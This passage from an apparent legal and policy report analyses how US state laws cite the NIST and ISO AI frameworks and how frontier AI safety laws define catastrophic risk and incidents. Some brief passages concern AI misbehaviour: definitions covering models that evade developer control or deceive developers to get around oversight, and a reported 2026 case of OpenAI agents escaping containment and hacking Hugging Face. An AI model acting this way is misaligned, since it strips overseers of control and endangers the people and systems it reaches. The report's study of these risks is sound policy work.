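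These figures come from an organization with a declared position, and they count seats, while influence also depends on who writes the drafts and who attends every meeting. Consultants may work for companies, public agencies or both. National standards bodies, not individual experts, cast the formal votes. Even so, a committee with four company employees for every civil society member will hear more about the cost of a requirement than about the people it protects.

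Outsiders cannot easily check the numbers. When the campaigners complained that JTC 21 publishes neither minutes nor a list of participants, the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) stated that every participant must respect the standards bodies' code of conduct, which includes transparency. The campaigners then complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The ombudsman put the complaint to the Commission's president in *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*.

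Two legal scholars, Karen Yeung and Shaw, want to move the most disputed subjects out of the committees. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* summarizes their argument that well-resourced companies can shape standards to suit their commercial interests. Where a digital product causes serious political disagreement, Yeung and Shaw would have the Commission oversee the requirements through "common specifications". The equivalent in an American state would be a state agency rule, which officials would have to write and defend in public.

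### What taking part costs

Sending comments to NIST is free. To work on an ISO or European standard, participants usually first join a national standards body or its mirror committee, often for a fee. Corporate Europe Observatory lists high fees among the barriers that keep civil society groups out.

Time is probably a bigger obstacle than money. ISO projects often run for two or three years, with regular online meetings, some travel and hundreds of comments to answer. An expert who gives one day a week for three years works about 150 days on one document. A large technology company can make this part of someone's job, and it benefits because its engineers learn early what the standard will require. A tenants' union or a disability rights group would be giving up staff time for work that mostly benefits people outside its membership.

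Europe has two partial remedies. First, EU law recognizes organizations that represent consumers, workers, small firms and environmental interests in standards work, but they have no vote. Second, the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains that any stakeholder in a member country can comment on a draft during the public enquiry, near the end of the process, without belonging to the national standards body. By then, the experts have spent many months on the structure and main requirements, and JTC 21 has set strict time limits for dealing with the comments.

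### The White House orders a revision

A state that refers to an outside text in its law risks having the text's author rewrite it. In June 2025, Texas Governor Greg Abbott signed the state's AI act, which lets companies rely on NIST's work as a defense. On July 23, the Trump administration told NIST in its AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and climate change from NIST's AI framework.

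The affected wording includes the title of one category in the Govern function, which contains the words "diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility", and subcategory Map 1.2, which calls for teams that reflect "demographic diversity". Deleting those phrases would change whom a company puts on its review teams but not the testing requirements. It is less clear what will happen to the material on fairness, because the Action Plan doesn't mention bias and NIST's editors will have to decide what counts as "DEI". The Generative AI Profile could lose more, since it treats information integrity, environmental impacts and harmful bias as separate risks, but the instruction names only the framework itself.

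NIST had not published a revised framework by early December 2026, more than sixteen months after the order, and none of the recent AI announcements it listed then concerned one. Version 1.0 therefore remains the current text. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a set of slides from March, lists the revision among the agency's tasks. The online edition of NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* carries a notice that a new version "is in progress", and the Playbook is to follow.

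In the meantime, NIST released a concept note in April for a profile on AI in critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. In November it published a report on handling AI incidents, based on a May workshop with more than 400 participants, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). The Action Plan had prompted that report too.

NIST's specialist center for AI has had two name changes and one change of emphasis. The Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST describes it on its *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page as industry's primary point of contact in the government for testing commercial systems. The center helps companies develop voluntary standards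 and evaluates models for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons.

CAISSI's documents are more technical than the framework. On November 24, the center opened a draft guide, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, for comment until February 22, 2027, according to NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is how much better a person can do something with an AI system's help than without it. A state that regulates frontier models could use a federal method for measuring uplift. The center's work offers much less to a state concerned with hiring, lending or companion chatbots, because it concentrates on national security.

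The new vocabulary comes from an executive order of September 29, 2026. As Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?*, the order directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The new term covers the same technologies, and the order does not change existing documents or statutory definitions. State laws still use "AI", and some refer to NIST's framework by its title. If NIST publishes the revised version under a new title, a company and an attorney general could disagree about whether it is the document the legislature meant.

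### The trade a legislature makes

The best argument for using these texts is that few states could have produced them. A committee with a handful of staff cannot collect comments from 240 organizations, and most states have no laboratory that studies how to test AI. The texts also let a company that sells the same software in Texas, New York and Germany keep one set of records, and NIST publishes tables, called crosswalks, that match parts of its framework with other standards. If 50 legislatures each wrote their own list of steps, the differences would hurt small companies most.

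NIST and ISO made their frameworks portable across sectors partly by leaving out numerical limits. A document that covers every sector can call for bias testing, but it can't easily set a limit on how much bias is acceptable. Legislators can use either text to make companies look for problems and keep records, but if they want fewer wrongful rejections or fewer missed suicide warnings, they have to set the limit themselves or give the job to an agency.

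Corporate influence over a general list of good practices does limited damage, since a company gains little from weakening a text that sets no limits. Uneven participation matters more when a committee chooses a test or an acceptable error rate, which is why campaigners watch JTC 21 so closely. American states would face the same problem if they persuaded standards bodies to write the precise requirements that the current texts lack.

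Critics also complain, with reason, that the texts change slowly. NIST released its framework two months after ChatGPT appeared and published the profile on generative AI eighteen months later. It planned a formal review of the framework by 2028, and ISO normally reviews a standard within five years, which for ISO/IEC 42001 also means 2028. A slow schedule at least gives companies time to build their procedures around a stable text. The Action Plan reduced that stability without making the framework more current, since none of the three deletions would add a test or cover a new kind of system.

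## Giving voluntary frameworks legal force, and the limits on doing so

The legal effect of NIST's framework depends on how a statute refers to it. A mandate requires a company to follow the framework or at least consider it. A presumption treats a company that followed the framework as having met some other duty, unless the opposing side proves otherwise. An affirmative defense lets a company that has violated the law escape liability by proving certain facts, which may include that it followed the framework. Colorado's 2024 act uses all three.

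### Mandates in Colorado and Montana

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) required a company that used a high-risk AI system to run a risk management program that was "reasonable considering" the guidance in "the latest version" of NIST's AI RMF, in ISO/IEC 42001, or in another recognized framework at least as strict as the act. Whether the program was reasonable also depended on the company's size, what it used the system for, and how much sensitive data was involved.

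This duty was weaker than an order to comply with NIST. Fryc describes the act as requiring a program that "aligns with" the frameworks, but a company could have departed from a subcategory and argued that its program was still reasonable for a business of its size, and in an enforcement case the attorney general would have had to prove that it wasn't. The attorney general could also designate further frameworks and write rules on what a program must contain. The duty applied only to businesses using the systems, not to the vendors selling them, and many businesses with fewer than 50 employees were exempt.

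Colorado repealed its clause before any company had to comply with it. Montana's mandate is in force, but it covers much less. The Montana Legislature's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) applies when a critical AI system wholly or partly controls a critical infrastructure facility. The operator must develop a reasonable risk management policy "after deploying the system", taking into account the latest version of NIST's framework, an ISO/IEC standard or another recognized framework. A plan the operator has already prepared under federal requirements is enough.

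The Montana clause is poorly drafted. It cites "ISO/IEC 4200", which is not an AI standard; ISO 4200 covers steel tubes. A judge would probably read it as 42001, and the clause's reference to other recognized frameworks would cover the gap anyway. A more serious problem is that the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), the bill that created the clause, defines critical AI as a system that makes or substantially contributes to a "consequential decision" but never defines that phrase. Colorado's list of consequential decisions covered jobs, loans and housing, which have little to do with running a dam.

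The Montana act also has no penalty and names no official to enforce the mandate. Its main purpose is to limit government restrictions on computing. According to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*, the bill originally required operators to be able to disable an AI system's control and return to human control within a reasonable time. Legislators removed this shutdown requirement, which an engineer could have tested. The act still requires a policy, but an operator can meet that duty with a document.

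### Presumptions in Colorado and Washington

Colorado's 2024 act also created a rebuttable presumption that a company had used reasonable care against discrimination if it complied with the section of the act that applied to it and with any rules from the attorney general. Lawyers often describe the presumption as a reward for following NIST, but the text does not support that. For a business using AI, the applicable section included the risk program, so NIST's framework mattered indirectly. The vendors' section covered documents and disclosures and did not mention a framework, so a vendor that followed every NIST subcategory could still have lost the presumption by failing to give its customers the required documents.

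The Washington State Legislature's *Substitute House Bill 2157* (2026) required companies using high-risk AI to have a risk management policy. The bill presumed that a policy was adequate if it aligned with the latest version of NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or another recognized framework at least as strict.

Another clause went further and presumed that AI systems conforming to any of these frameworks, "or parts thereof", met the bill's "related requirements". It did not require the other frameworks to be as strict as NIST's or ISO's. The wording resembles a provision in the EU's AI Act, but the European Commission checks a standard before companies can rely on it in this way, and Washington's bill gave no official that job. A judge would have had to decide which frameworks counted as recognized, which parts were enough, and which requirements were related to them. The clause also fits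 ISO/IEC 42001 poorly, because that standard covers an organization's management rather than an AI system.

The bill said its presumption of reasonable care was rebuttable but did not say that about the presumptions attached to the frameworks. Courts usually let the other side rebut a presumption unless the legislature makes it conclusive, so the person suing would probably have had to show that a company with the right documents had still fallen short.

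A House committee approved Washington's HB 2157 on January 27, 2026. The bill reached the floor calendar, but on February 19 it went to the Rules Committee's "X" file and died there, according to LegiScan's *WA HB2157* (2026). One of the 20 floor amendments on file, the Washington State Legislature's *2157-S AMH KEAT POOL 217* (2026), would have added the EU AI Act to the list of frameworks and created a presumption that a company following any of them met every requirement in the bill. Washington's AI task force still used NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as its governance model in its final report in July, according to PIA Western Alliance, an insurance agents' association.

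### What the Texas defense covers

Texas's HB 149 prohibits certain intentional uses of AI, including developing or deploying a system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Summaries of the law's defense are often too broad. Fryc describes a defense for companies that comply with NIST's framework or another recognized one. *Texas 89th Legislature*, a summary by the law firm Jackson Walker, likewise lists substantial compliance with a NIST document as a separate ground for the defense.

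Section 552.105(e) of the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* is narrower. A defendant may not be found liable if another person uses its system in a prohibited way, or if "the defendant discovers a violation of this chapter through" one of four routes:

- feedback from a developer, deployer or other person who believes a violation has occurred;
- testing, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the system fail);
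- following guidelines set by state agencies;
- an internal review process, if the defendant substantially complies with the most recent version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognized risk framework.

All four routes require the company to discover the violation. The NIST framework matters only in the last, where an internal review counts only if the company follows the framework. Under this text, following the framework perfectly is no defense for a company that never finds its own violation, but a company that finds one by testing has a defense even if it has never consulted the framework. Norton Rose Fulbright's *The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* also reads the clause as a safe harbor for companies that find violations "through their own efforts".

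The Texas Legislature knew how to write the broader version, because in a data security statute it had made conformity to a current version of a listed framework the test of a company's security program.

The bill's history also supports the narrow reading. As introduced, the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* required a company to discover and cure the violation to use the defense. It already tied the framework to internal review, and it named NIST's AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001. The Senate committee's substitute, the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, no longer had the words "and cures" in the defense. It named the Generative AI Profile instead of the AI RMF and did not name ISO/IEC 42001.

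Without "and cures", the clause, read literally, would let a company find a violation through testing, leave it in place and still escape liability. The clause also sets no deadline for the discovery, so a company might argue that it "discovered" the problem in a review it began after the attorney general's letter arrived. A rejected applicant's complaint might count as feedback from an "other person". The text does not settle whether the company must find the violation before the state does, but a Texas court could require this, since judges tend to avoid readings that would make a law pointless.

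Two other provisions probably protect more companies than the framework clause. The attorney general must give a company written notice and 60 days to fix a violation, and cannot sue if the company does so and documents the fix. The act also presumes that every defendant used reasonable care, whether or not it follows a framework. That presumption may have little effect, because none of the act's prohibitions imposes a duty of reasonable care. It seems to be left over from the broader bill that HB 149 replaced.

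| Clause | Framework it names | Who may add others | Who has to prove what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado 2024, mandate (repealed) | Latest AI RMF; ISO/IEC 42001 | The attorney general; a court could also accept an equally strict recognized framework | The attorney general, that the program was unreasonable |
| Montana, mandate | Latest AI RMF; "ISO/IEC 4200" | No official; any recognized framework counts | Unclear, since the act has no enforcement clause |
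| Colorado 2024, presumption (repealed) | None directly | The attorney general, through rules | The company, that it complied with its section; then the attorney general, that it was still careless |
| Washington HB 2157, presumption (died) | Latest AI RMF; ISO/IEC 42001 | No official; other recognized frameworks count | The company, that it conformed; then probably the other side |
| Colorado 2024, defense (repealed) | Latest AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 together | The attorney general; equally strict recognized frameworks also count | The company |
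| Texas, defense | Latest Generative AI Profile | No official; any recognized framework counts | Not stated; normally the party relying on an exception |

Colorado's defense was the strictest on the list. Under the Colorado General Assembly (2024) text, a company had to discover and cure the violation and also comply with the named frameworks or an accepted substitute. The attorney general could set the process for recognizing other frameworks. Nobody in Texas has that power, so a judge would decide whether a trade association's framework, for example, is "nationally recognized".

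### A hiring tool under three kinds of law

Suppose an employer in the state uses a vendor's software to rank job applicants, and the software advances women at two-thirds the rate of men for reasons unrelated to the job. The vendor follows NIST's AI RMF. It tested for bias, recorded the gap, decided the gap was within its own risk tolerance and kept selling the product.

In Texas, the attorney general would probably lose even if the defendant never cited NIST. The act prohibits developing a system with the intent to discriminate, and under the act a disparate impact (a worse result for one group) does not prove intent by itself. The recorded gap is evidence of impact. A woman the software rejected can file a complaint with the attorney general, but she can't sue under the act.

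The framework would matter only if the facts were worse. If emails showed that a manager at the vendor chose a scoring feature to screen women out, the vendor could still avoid a lawsuit by curing the violation within 60 days of the notice. If it didn't, it would face a penalty of $10,000 to $12,000 for a curable violation, or $80,000 to $200,000 for one that can't be cured, unless it had a defense. Its use of the AI RMF would help if its own compliance staff had found the emails during an internal review. The Generative AI Profile is a poor fit because the software ranks people and doesn't generate content, but the AI RMF should qualify as another recognized framework. If a journalist had found the emails first, following NIST's framework would not be enough for a defense.

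Texas cities can't fill the gap, because HB 149 overrides any local rule on the use of AI systems.

Colorado's repealed act defined algorithmic discrimination to include unlawful impact, so intent would not have mattered. The act required the vendor to take reasonable care to protect against foreseeable discrimination. To be presumed to have met this duty, the vendor had to describe the known risks to the employer and publish a summary of how it managed them. If its testing showed that the deployed software had probably caused discrimination, it also had 90 days to tell the attorney general and its customers.

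A vendor that recorded the gap but did not disclose it would have broken that last rule and lost the presumption. Its NIST records would have helped the attorney general, who could demand the vendor's documentation on how it had evaluated the software. The affirmative defense would also have failed, because the vendor had not cured anything and had followed only one of the two frameworks that the defense named together. The vendor could have argued that the AI RMF alone was an equally strict substitute, but that reading would have made the reference to ISO/IEC 42001 pointless.

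If the vendor had made every disclosure, it would have had the presumption, and the attorney general would have had to prove carelessness, with the gap as his best evidence. The employer had separate duties, including the risk program and a yearly impact assessment.

Under the replacement act, discrimination claims rest on older laws. Morrison Foerster (2026) explains that courts may divide fault between developer and deployer according to each one's responsibility, and that a developer is liable only if customers used the system as intended and the system materially contributed to the violation. The developer could offer its NIST records to argue for a smaller share of the fault, but the statute gives them no special weight.

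In an ordinary negligence suit, a rejected job applicant would have to prove that the software vendor owed her a duty of care, breached it and caused her loss. Many courts would hesitate to find a duty, because she had no contract with the vendor and her loss was financial rather than physical. Applicants therefore usually sue under employment discrimination statutes. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California held in 2024 that a software vendor could be liable under those statutes as the employers' agent. Complying with the NIST framework is not a defense to a disparate impact claim, which depends on whether the selection method produced an unjustified gap between groups.

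If the negligence claim reached a jury, both sides would use the framework as evidence. The vendor would argue that a careful company does what NIST recommends. Fryc quotes a federal court in Florida that called advisory guidelines admissible "while not conclusive". The classic authority is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios, although most owners did not supply them. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. The applicant would argue that the vendor knew about the gap because it had recorded the figure. Fryc notes that juries have been able to award punitive damages against manufacturers that met industry standards but knew of a remaining danger and failed to warn people.

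Fryc concludes that following NIST or ISO standards can be "dispositive" in most strict liability cases, which depend on whether a product was defective rather than on the maker's care. That seems too strong, because the decisions only allow a jury to hear about industry standards, and a minority of states, including Pennsylvania, exclude that evidence in these cases.

### Why future editions raise a constitutional problem

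A legislature incorporates a document by reference when it adopts the document by name. A static reference fixes one edition, such as "AI RMF 1.0, published January 2023". A dynamic reference also covers future editions. All the framework clauses described here are dynamic, since they refer to the "latest" or "most recent" version.

State constitutions give lawmaking power to the legislature. Courts rarely object to a static reference, which adopts a fixed version of a document, because legislators could read the text before they voted. A dynamic reference also adopts later versions, so whoever edits the document can change the law without a legislative vote. The constitutional objection is stronger when the editor is a private association that voters cannot remove.

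In *State v. Crawford* (1919), the Kansas Supreme Court struck down a state law requiring electrical wiring to follow the National Electrical Code, a private code that its sponsors revised regularly. The court reasoned that if legislators wanted a rule from the code to be law, they should put that rule in a bill and pass it.

Pennsylvania's supreme court took a similar view a century later in *Protz v. Workers' Compensation Appeal Board* (2017). A statute required doctors to rate injured workers' impairment under "the most recent edition" of a guide published by the American Medical Association (AMA). Workers rated below 50% could lose their status as totally disabled, which limited their benefits to 500 weeks. The guide was in its fourth edition when the statute passed in 1996. Mary Ann Protz's doctor used the sixth and rated her at 10%. The court struck down the whole rating section because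 the AMA could change the method whenever and however it liked, with no public hearing and no policy from the legislature to guide the changes. In 2018 legislators passed a replacement that named a specific printing of the sixth edition and lowered the threshold to 35%.

Other courts have upheld similar clauses. New Mexico's supreme court accepted a reference to the latest edition of the same AMA guide in *Madrid v. St. Joseph Hospital* (1996). In *State v. Wakeen* (1953), Wisconsin's supreme court upheld a definition of "drug" that relied on current pharmaceutical reference books. It reasoned that the publishers wrote the books for their own professional purposes and were not using power given to them by the legislature. This is often called the independent significance argument.

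The main Texas case is *Texas Boll Weevil Eradication Foundation v. Lewellen* (1997). The legislature had let cotton growers set up a private foundation to fight an insect pest. The foundation could charge growers, enter their land, and have their crops destroyed if they didn't pay. The Texas Supreme Court held that the legislature had given a private body too much power, and listed eight questions for such cases. The table applies those questions to the Texas AI clause, using ISO/IEC 42001 as the "other recognized framework" because ISO and IEC are private.

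| Question from *Lewellen* | For the clause | Against the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Can a state body review the private body's actions? | A judge decides whether a framework is "recognized" and whether the company complied | No Texas official reviews a new edition |
| Do the people affected have a voice in its decisions? | Companies can join national committees | Texas job applicants and consumers have almost none |
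| Does it apply the law to individuals? | No, it only writes the text | Private certifiers' findings could carry weight in court |
| Does it have a financial interest that conflicts with its public role? | ISO gains little from any one Texas case | Its committees include companies that would use the defense |
| Can it define crimes or impose criminal penalties? | No, the act's penalties are civil | – |
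| Is the delegation narrow in time and subject? | It affects one route of one defense | It has no end date |
| Does it have special expertise? | Yes | – |
| Did the legislature give it standards to follow? | The framework must be recognized and must manage AI risk | The legislature gave no instructions on content |

The clause does better than the boll weevil program on most of these questions. The foundation took growers' money and access to their land against their will, whereas no company has to use ISO/IEC 42001. But Texas courts also apply the test to less extreme facts. In *FM Properties v. City of Austin* (2000), the Texas Supreme Court used the same questions to strike down a law that let large landowners write their own water quality plans and so avoid some city rules. The owners had not imposed anything on anyone, but had used a private document to escape regulation, which is closer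 to what a defendant does with a framework defense. Unlike the landowners, who wrote the plans for their own land, a single company can't rewrite an ISO standard to fit its own case.

NIST raises a slightly different problem because it is a public agency. The questions in *Lewellen* are about private bodies, and courts generally allow more delegation to public ones. But NIST answers to the US president, not to the Texas legislature, and some state courts have refused to let future federal rules become state law automatically. For example, the White House ordered certain topics removed from the AI RMF, and under Colorado's 2024 act, such a federal edit could have changed what a Colorado employer had to consider.

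The strongest defense of these clauses is that they give the frameworks little binding force. Colorado asked whether a program was reasonable "considering" NIST's guidance, and Montana asks operators only to consider it. A company could disagree with a new edition and explain why. The Pennsylvania doctors, by contrast, had to use the AMA's method, and the result decided a worker's benefits. Washington's bill would have been easier to attack, because its presumption could have changed the outcome of a lawsuit and a looser edition would have made the bill's duties easier to meet without a vote by the legislature.

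A court with doubts about a clause could also uphold it by reading "most recent version" as the version that existed when the legislature acted. The result would be the same for now, but the two readings will differ once NIST issues a new edition.

It is hard to see who would bring the Texas question to court. A defendant would want to rely on the clause rather than challenge it. The attorney general could argue that a later edition doesn't bind the state, but that would mean challenging a statute his office normally defends. Mandates are more open to challenge because a company facing a penalty has a strong reason to contest the clause behind it.

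A legislature can avoid most of the risk by naming an edition and letting a state agency adopt later ones after public comment. Later editions then get their legal force from agency rules, which courts are used to reviewing. New York's S 1169 and Colorado's 2024 act came close to this by letting the attorney general designate frameworks, but both also accepted NIST's framework without requiring designation. Agency adoption takes time and staff work, but leaving the problem to the courts can be slow too. After *Protz*, Pennsylvania had no valid rating system for about sixteen months.

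### Standards that people must pay to read

Dynamic references also make it harder for people to find out what the law is. US copyright does not protect works by federal employees, such as NIST's texts, but ISO and IEC hold the copyright in ISO/IEC 42001 and charge around 200 Swiss francs for a copy. If a company claims that its hiring tool meets the standard, a rejected applicant has to buy a copy to check what the claim means.

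American courts have moved toward free access, though by different arguments. Peter Veeck posted the building codes of two small Texas towns online. The towns had adopted a private association's model code, and the association claimed copyright. In *Veeck v. Southern Building Code Congress International* (2002), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, held that the text became free to copy once it was the towns' law. The judges distinguished model codes, which associations write so that governments will enact them, from outside standards that a law only refers to. ISO/IEC 42001 looks more like the second kind, since ISO and IEC wrote it for companies around the world.

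In *Georgia v. Public.Resource.Org* (2020), the Supreme Court held that Georgia could not claim copyright in the official notes to its statutes, because legislators cannot be "authors" of what they produce in their official role. The decision offers little guidance on private standards such as ISO's, because the experts who write them are not legislators.

A more useful route is fair use, which permits some copying of protected works. Public.Resource.Org, a nonprofit that publishes legal materials, had posted hundreds of technical standards incorporated into government rules. ASTM, which publishes standards for materials and products, and two other standards bodies sued. In *ASTM v. Public.Resource.Org* (2023), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that posting incorporated standards for free, without commercial purpose, was fair use. The evidence of lost sales was weak, and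 the standards bodies already let people read the standards online for free. The court did not decide whether the standards bodies had lost their copyright.

In that case, the trial judge allowed most of the postings but not those of about thirty standards whose text differed in substance from the editions that agencies had adopted. A law that always refers to the latest edition would make that distinction harder to apply, because each new edition might become part of the law on the day its publisher released it. It is also unclear whether "considering" a standard, as in Colorado and Montana, incorporates it at all. A nonprofit that posted ISO/IEC 42001 relying on Montana's clause would be taking a real legal risk, even if the clause had the right number.

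A later case concerns commercial copying. UpCodes, a company that sells software for architects and builders, posts standards that building codes incorporate. In October 2024 a federal judge in Philadelphia refused ASTM's request for an order to take them down while the case continued, finding that UpCodes was likely to succeed with its fair use argument. ASTM appealed. Standards bodies have also asked Congress to pass the Pro Codes Act, which would confirm that they keep copyright in incorporated standards if people can read them online for free. In July 2024 a House majority voted for the bill, but it fell short of the two-thirds that the fast-track procedure required.

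The standards bodies' main argument against free access is that sales help pay for the staff who run their committees. If every standard became free once a legislature mentioned it, the bodies might produce fewer standards or rely more on companies' contributions. Relying more on those contributions would worsen the imbalance on committees such as JTC 21. However, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled in March 2024 that the public interest required access to four toy safety standards that formed part of EU law, despite the publishers' copyright.

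State legislators can largely avoid the dispute by choosing which documents their laws name. The Texas defense now names only a free federal text, although companies may still rely on ISO/IEC 42001 as another recognized framework. A state that wants to name a standard that is sold could first negotiate free online reading access, which many American standards bodies already provide for standards cited in federal regulations. The rejected applicant could then read what the standard requires, but she would still have to sue to get the vendor's own records.

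## Laws that make AI companies write their own rules

California requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, unlike vendors of hiring software, to publish the rules they use to judge those models. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect in 2027. In all three states the developers write the rules themselves, so the legislatures have left even more of the technical content to the regulated companies than Colorado or Texas did by naming NIST's framework.

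### One design in three states

California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 put their main duties on a "large frontier developer". This is a company that has trained a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations and whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The company must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk.

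The state attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or departs from its own framework. California limits the penalty to $1 million per violation, while New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for repeat violations. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

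Smaller companies that have trained a model of this size must also publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about serious incidents. However, the clauses that penalize companies for not doing so apply only to large developers, so a smaller one that hid an incident would face no penalty under them.

California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York amended its act in March 2026 to follow California's closely. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois law on July 6, but it doesn't require a framework until 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The firm regards the three laws as a de facto national standard, since developers will operate in all three states. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Cities have little room to add anything, because California and Illinois bar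 local rules on frontier models, at least where they concern catastrophic risk. New York's act doesn't address local rules.

According to Lawfare, a few developers, such as Anthropic, already published this kind of material voluntarily, and SB 53 requires the rest to do so. California and New York both included a finding that not all developers were disclosing enough.

### Ten topics and who fills them in

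The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" ten topics.

| Topic | What the developer must describe | What it decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Outside standards | How it incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices | Which standards, and how much of each |
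| Thresholds | How it defines and assesses capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk | Where each threshold lies and which tests to use |
| Mitigations | How it applies safeguards after those assessments | Which safeguards, and how strong |
| Review | How it reviews risks and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house | What result would stop a release |
| Outside evaluators | How it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards | Which ones, for how long and with what access |
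| Updates | When it revises the framework, and when a changed model needs a new report | The criteria for both |
| Security | How it protects unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | The level of protection |
| Incidents | How it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents | Its monitoring methods |
| Governance | How it makes sure that staff follow these processes | Who has the authority to say no |
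| Internal use | How it manages risk from its own use of its models, including a model that gets around oversight | How much risk to accept |

The last column contains most of what an engineer would expect to find in a standard. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to give outside testers two weeks with every new model. If it releases a model after giving them three days, the attorney general can seek a penalty. A rival that promises no minimum can give its testers three days without breaking any rule. A firmer promise therefore carries more legal risk, which gives a company's lawyers a reason to add words like "where appropriate".

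California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers the same ten topics but requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" them, and Illinois uses the same verb. A company could describe its approach to outside standards by stating that it read NIST's framework and chose not to use it. New York's "handles" suggests an account of what the company actually does, though neither verb sets a minimum level of safety. New York's law also says "in detail", which gives the attorney general an argument that a vague document doesn't comply.

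Letting developers choose their standards does avoid one problem with the laws that refer to NIST's "latest version". If NIST rewrites its framework, a developer's legal duties change only when the developer adopts the new text.

### The words the state fixed

Legislators were far more exact about which disasters count. In all three laws, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

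- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

A chatbot that contributed to 60 suicides over a year would fall outside this definition, because the deaths would not come from a single incident. The developer can't change the definition in its framework, though it can also promise to manage other risks.

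The laws also set the deadlines for reporting a "critical safety incident". California gives developers 15 days from discovery. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours from when they know enough to reasonably believe one has happened. In all three states the limit is 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

Those deadlines apply only to events that meet the definition of an incident, and few will. Three of the four kinds of incident require death, bodily injury or actual harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

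In 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of their containment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California officials said the event did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Senator Wiener said Newsom should not have vetoed the broader SB 1047. New York's shorter reporting deadline would have made no difference, because its law defines an incident the same way.

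SB 53's whistleblower protections define the same term more broadly, to include the theft of model weights that causes only property damage.

The laws are specific mainly about minor details of the report that accompanies each new model. Every frontier developer must list, among other things, the model's release date, the languages it supports and the developer's website address. Large developers must also include "summaries" of their risk assessments and the results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The legislatures set no minimum length or level of detail for these summaries. Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

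Large developers also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. A California developer can choose a different schedule by notifying the state in writing, while in New York and Illinois the agency has to agree to it. All three states exempt these summaries from public records laws, so outsiders will learn of them only through what the agencies choose to include in their yearly reports.

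### Four ways to define a biological weapons threshold

The statutes refer to "expert-level assistance" with a biological weapon, but each developer decides what evidence would show that its model can give such help. Three large developers wrote the following thresholds.

| Developer and document | Whom the model helps | What the help makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, April 2025 edition | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Creating a known biological or chemical threat |
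| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, February 2026 edition | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Making or obtaining, and also deploying, a known type of chemical or biological weapon that could cause catastrophic damage |
| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework*, September 2025 edition | Actors with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" in scenarios the company has chosen |

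A model that can guide a biology graduate through making a known pathogen but can't help spread it would cross OpenAI's threshold, which requires help only with creating the threat. It might not cross Anthropic's, which also covers deploying the pathogen. Whether it crossed Google's would depend on Google's scenarios and how much harm its staff estimated in each.

A threshold's baseline matters as much as its wording. OpenAI measures how much help a model adds beyond the tools available in 2021. A company that used a rival's newest public chatbot as its baseline would find much less added help, and its models might never reach its threshold. The statutes limit this a little, because they exclude public information only if it is available from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer can't claim that exclusion by pointing to another company's AI.

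None of the three companies gives a number for how much help is too much. Elon Musk's company xAI did publish a number in its August 2025 *Risk Management Framework*, which aimed for a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests, such as those for help with a weapon. This limit is easy to check, but it measures how often a model refuses rather than what it knows. If a model answered 4% of such requests and each attempt were independent, a user who tried 20 times would have a 56% chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts are not independent, and a skilled user would learn from each refusal.

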